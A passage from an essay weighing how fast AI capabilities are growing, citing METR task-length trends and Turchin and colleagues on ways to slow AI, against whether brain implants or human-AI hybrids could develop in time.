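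The evidence since then shows no general slowdown. METR's November update found that task lengths were still growing exponentially. In its report on Anthropic, METR also said it had seen no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident. Much of this evidence concerns models built or begun before Amodei's essay, so it is too early to say that the call has failed. But OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI in October than in September, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which gives it more investors who expect growth.

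In 2019, Turchin and colleagues already doubted that AI progress could easily be slowed. They noted that the 2008 recession had no measurable effect on it, and thought an economic collapse would slow it significantly only if it was large enough to disrupt world trade. Public fear, heavy regulation or a loss of interest in the field might also slow it. They suggested drawing the best researchers away from AI and into other projects. If those researchers moved into neuroscience, this could both slow AI and speed up work on hybrids, though it would work less well once AI agents could replace them.

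A modest slowdown would not change the comparison much. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it would still grow about a thousandfold in six years. To give implants a real chance, a slowdown would have to be much deeper or last through several rounds of trials, probably for a decade or more. It would also have to cover every country with a leading AI company and still allow the AI used in decoders and neuroscience, which would require a clear line between those systems and dangerous ones.

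A ten-year delay might also allow progress on aligning AI directly, which would reduce the need for hybrids. Without that progress, the enhanced people would still face the risk of a second transition when the slowdown ended.
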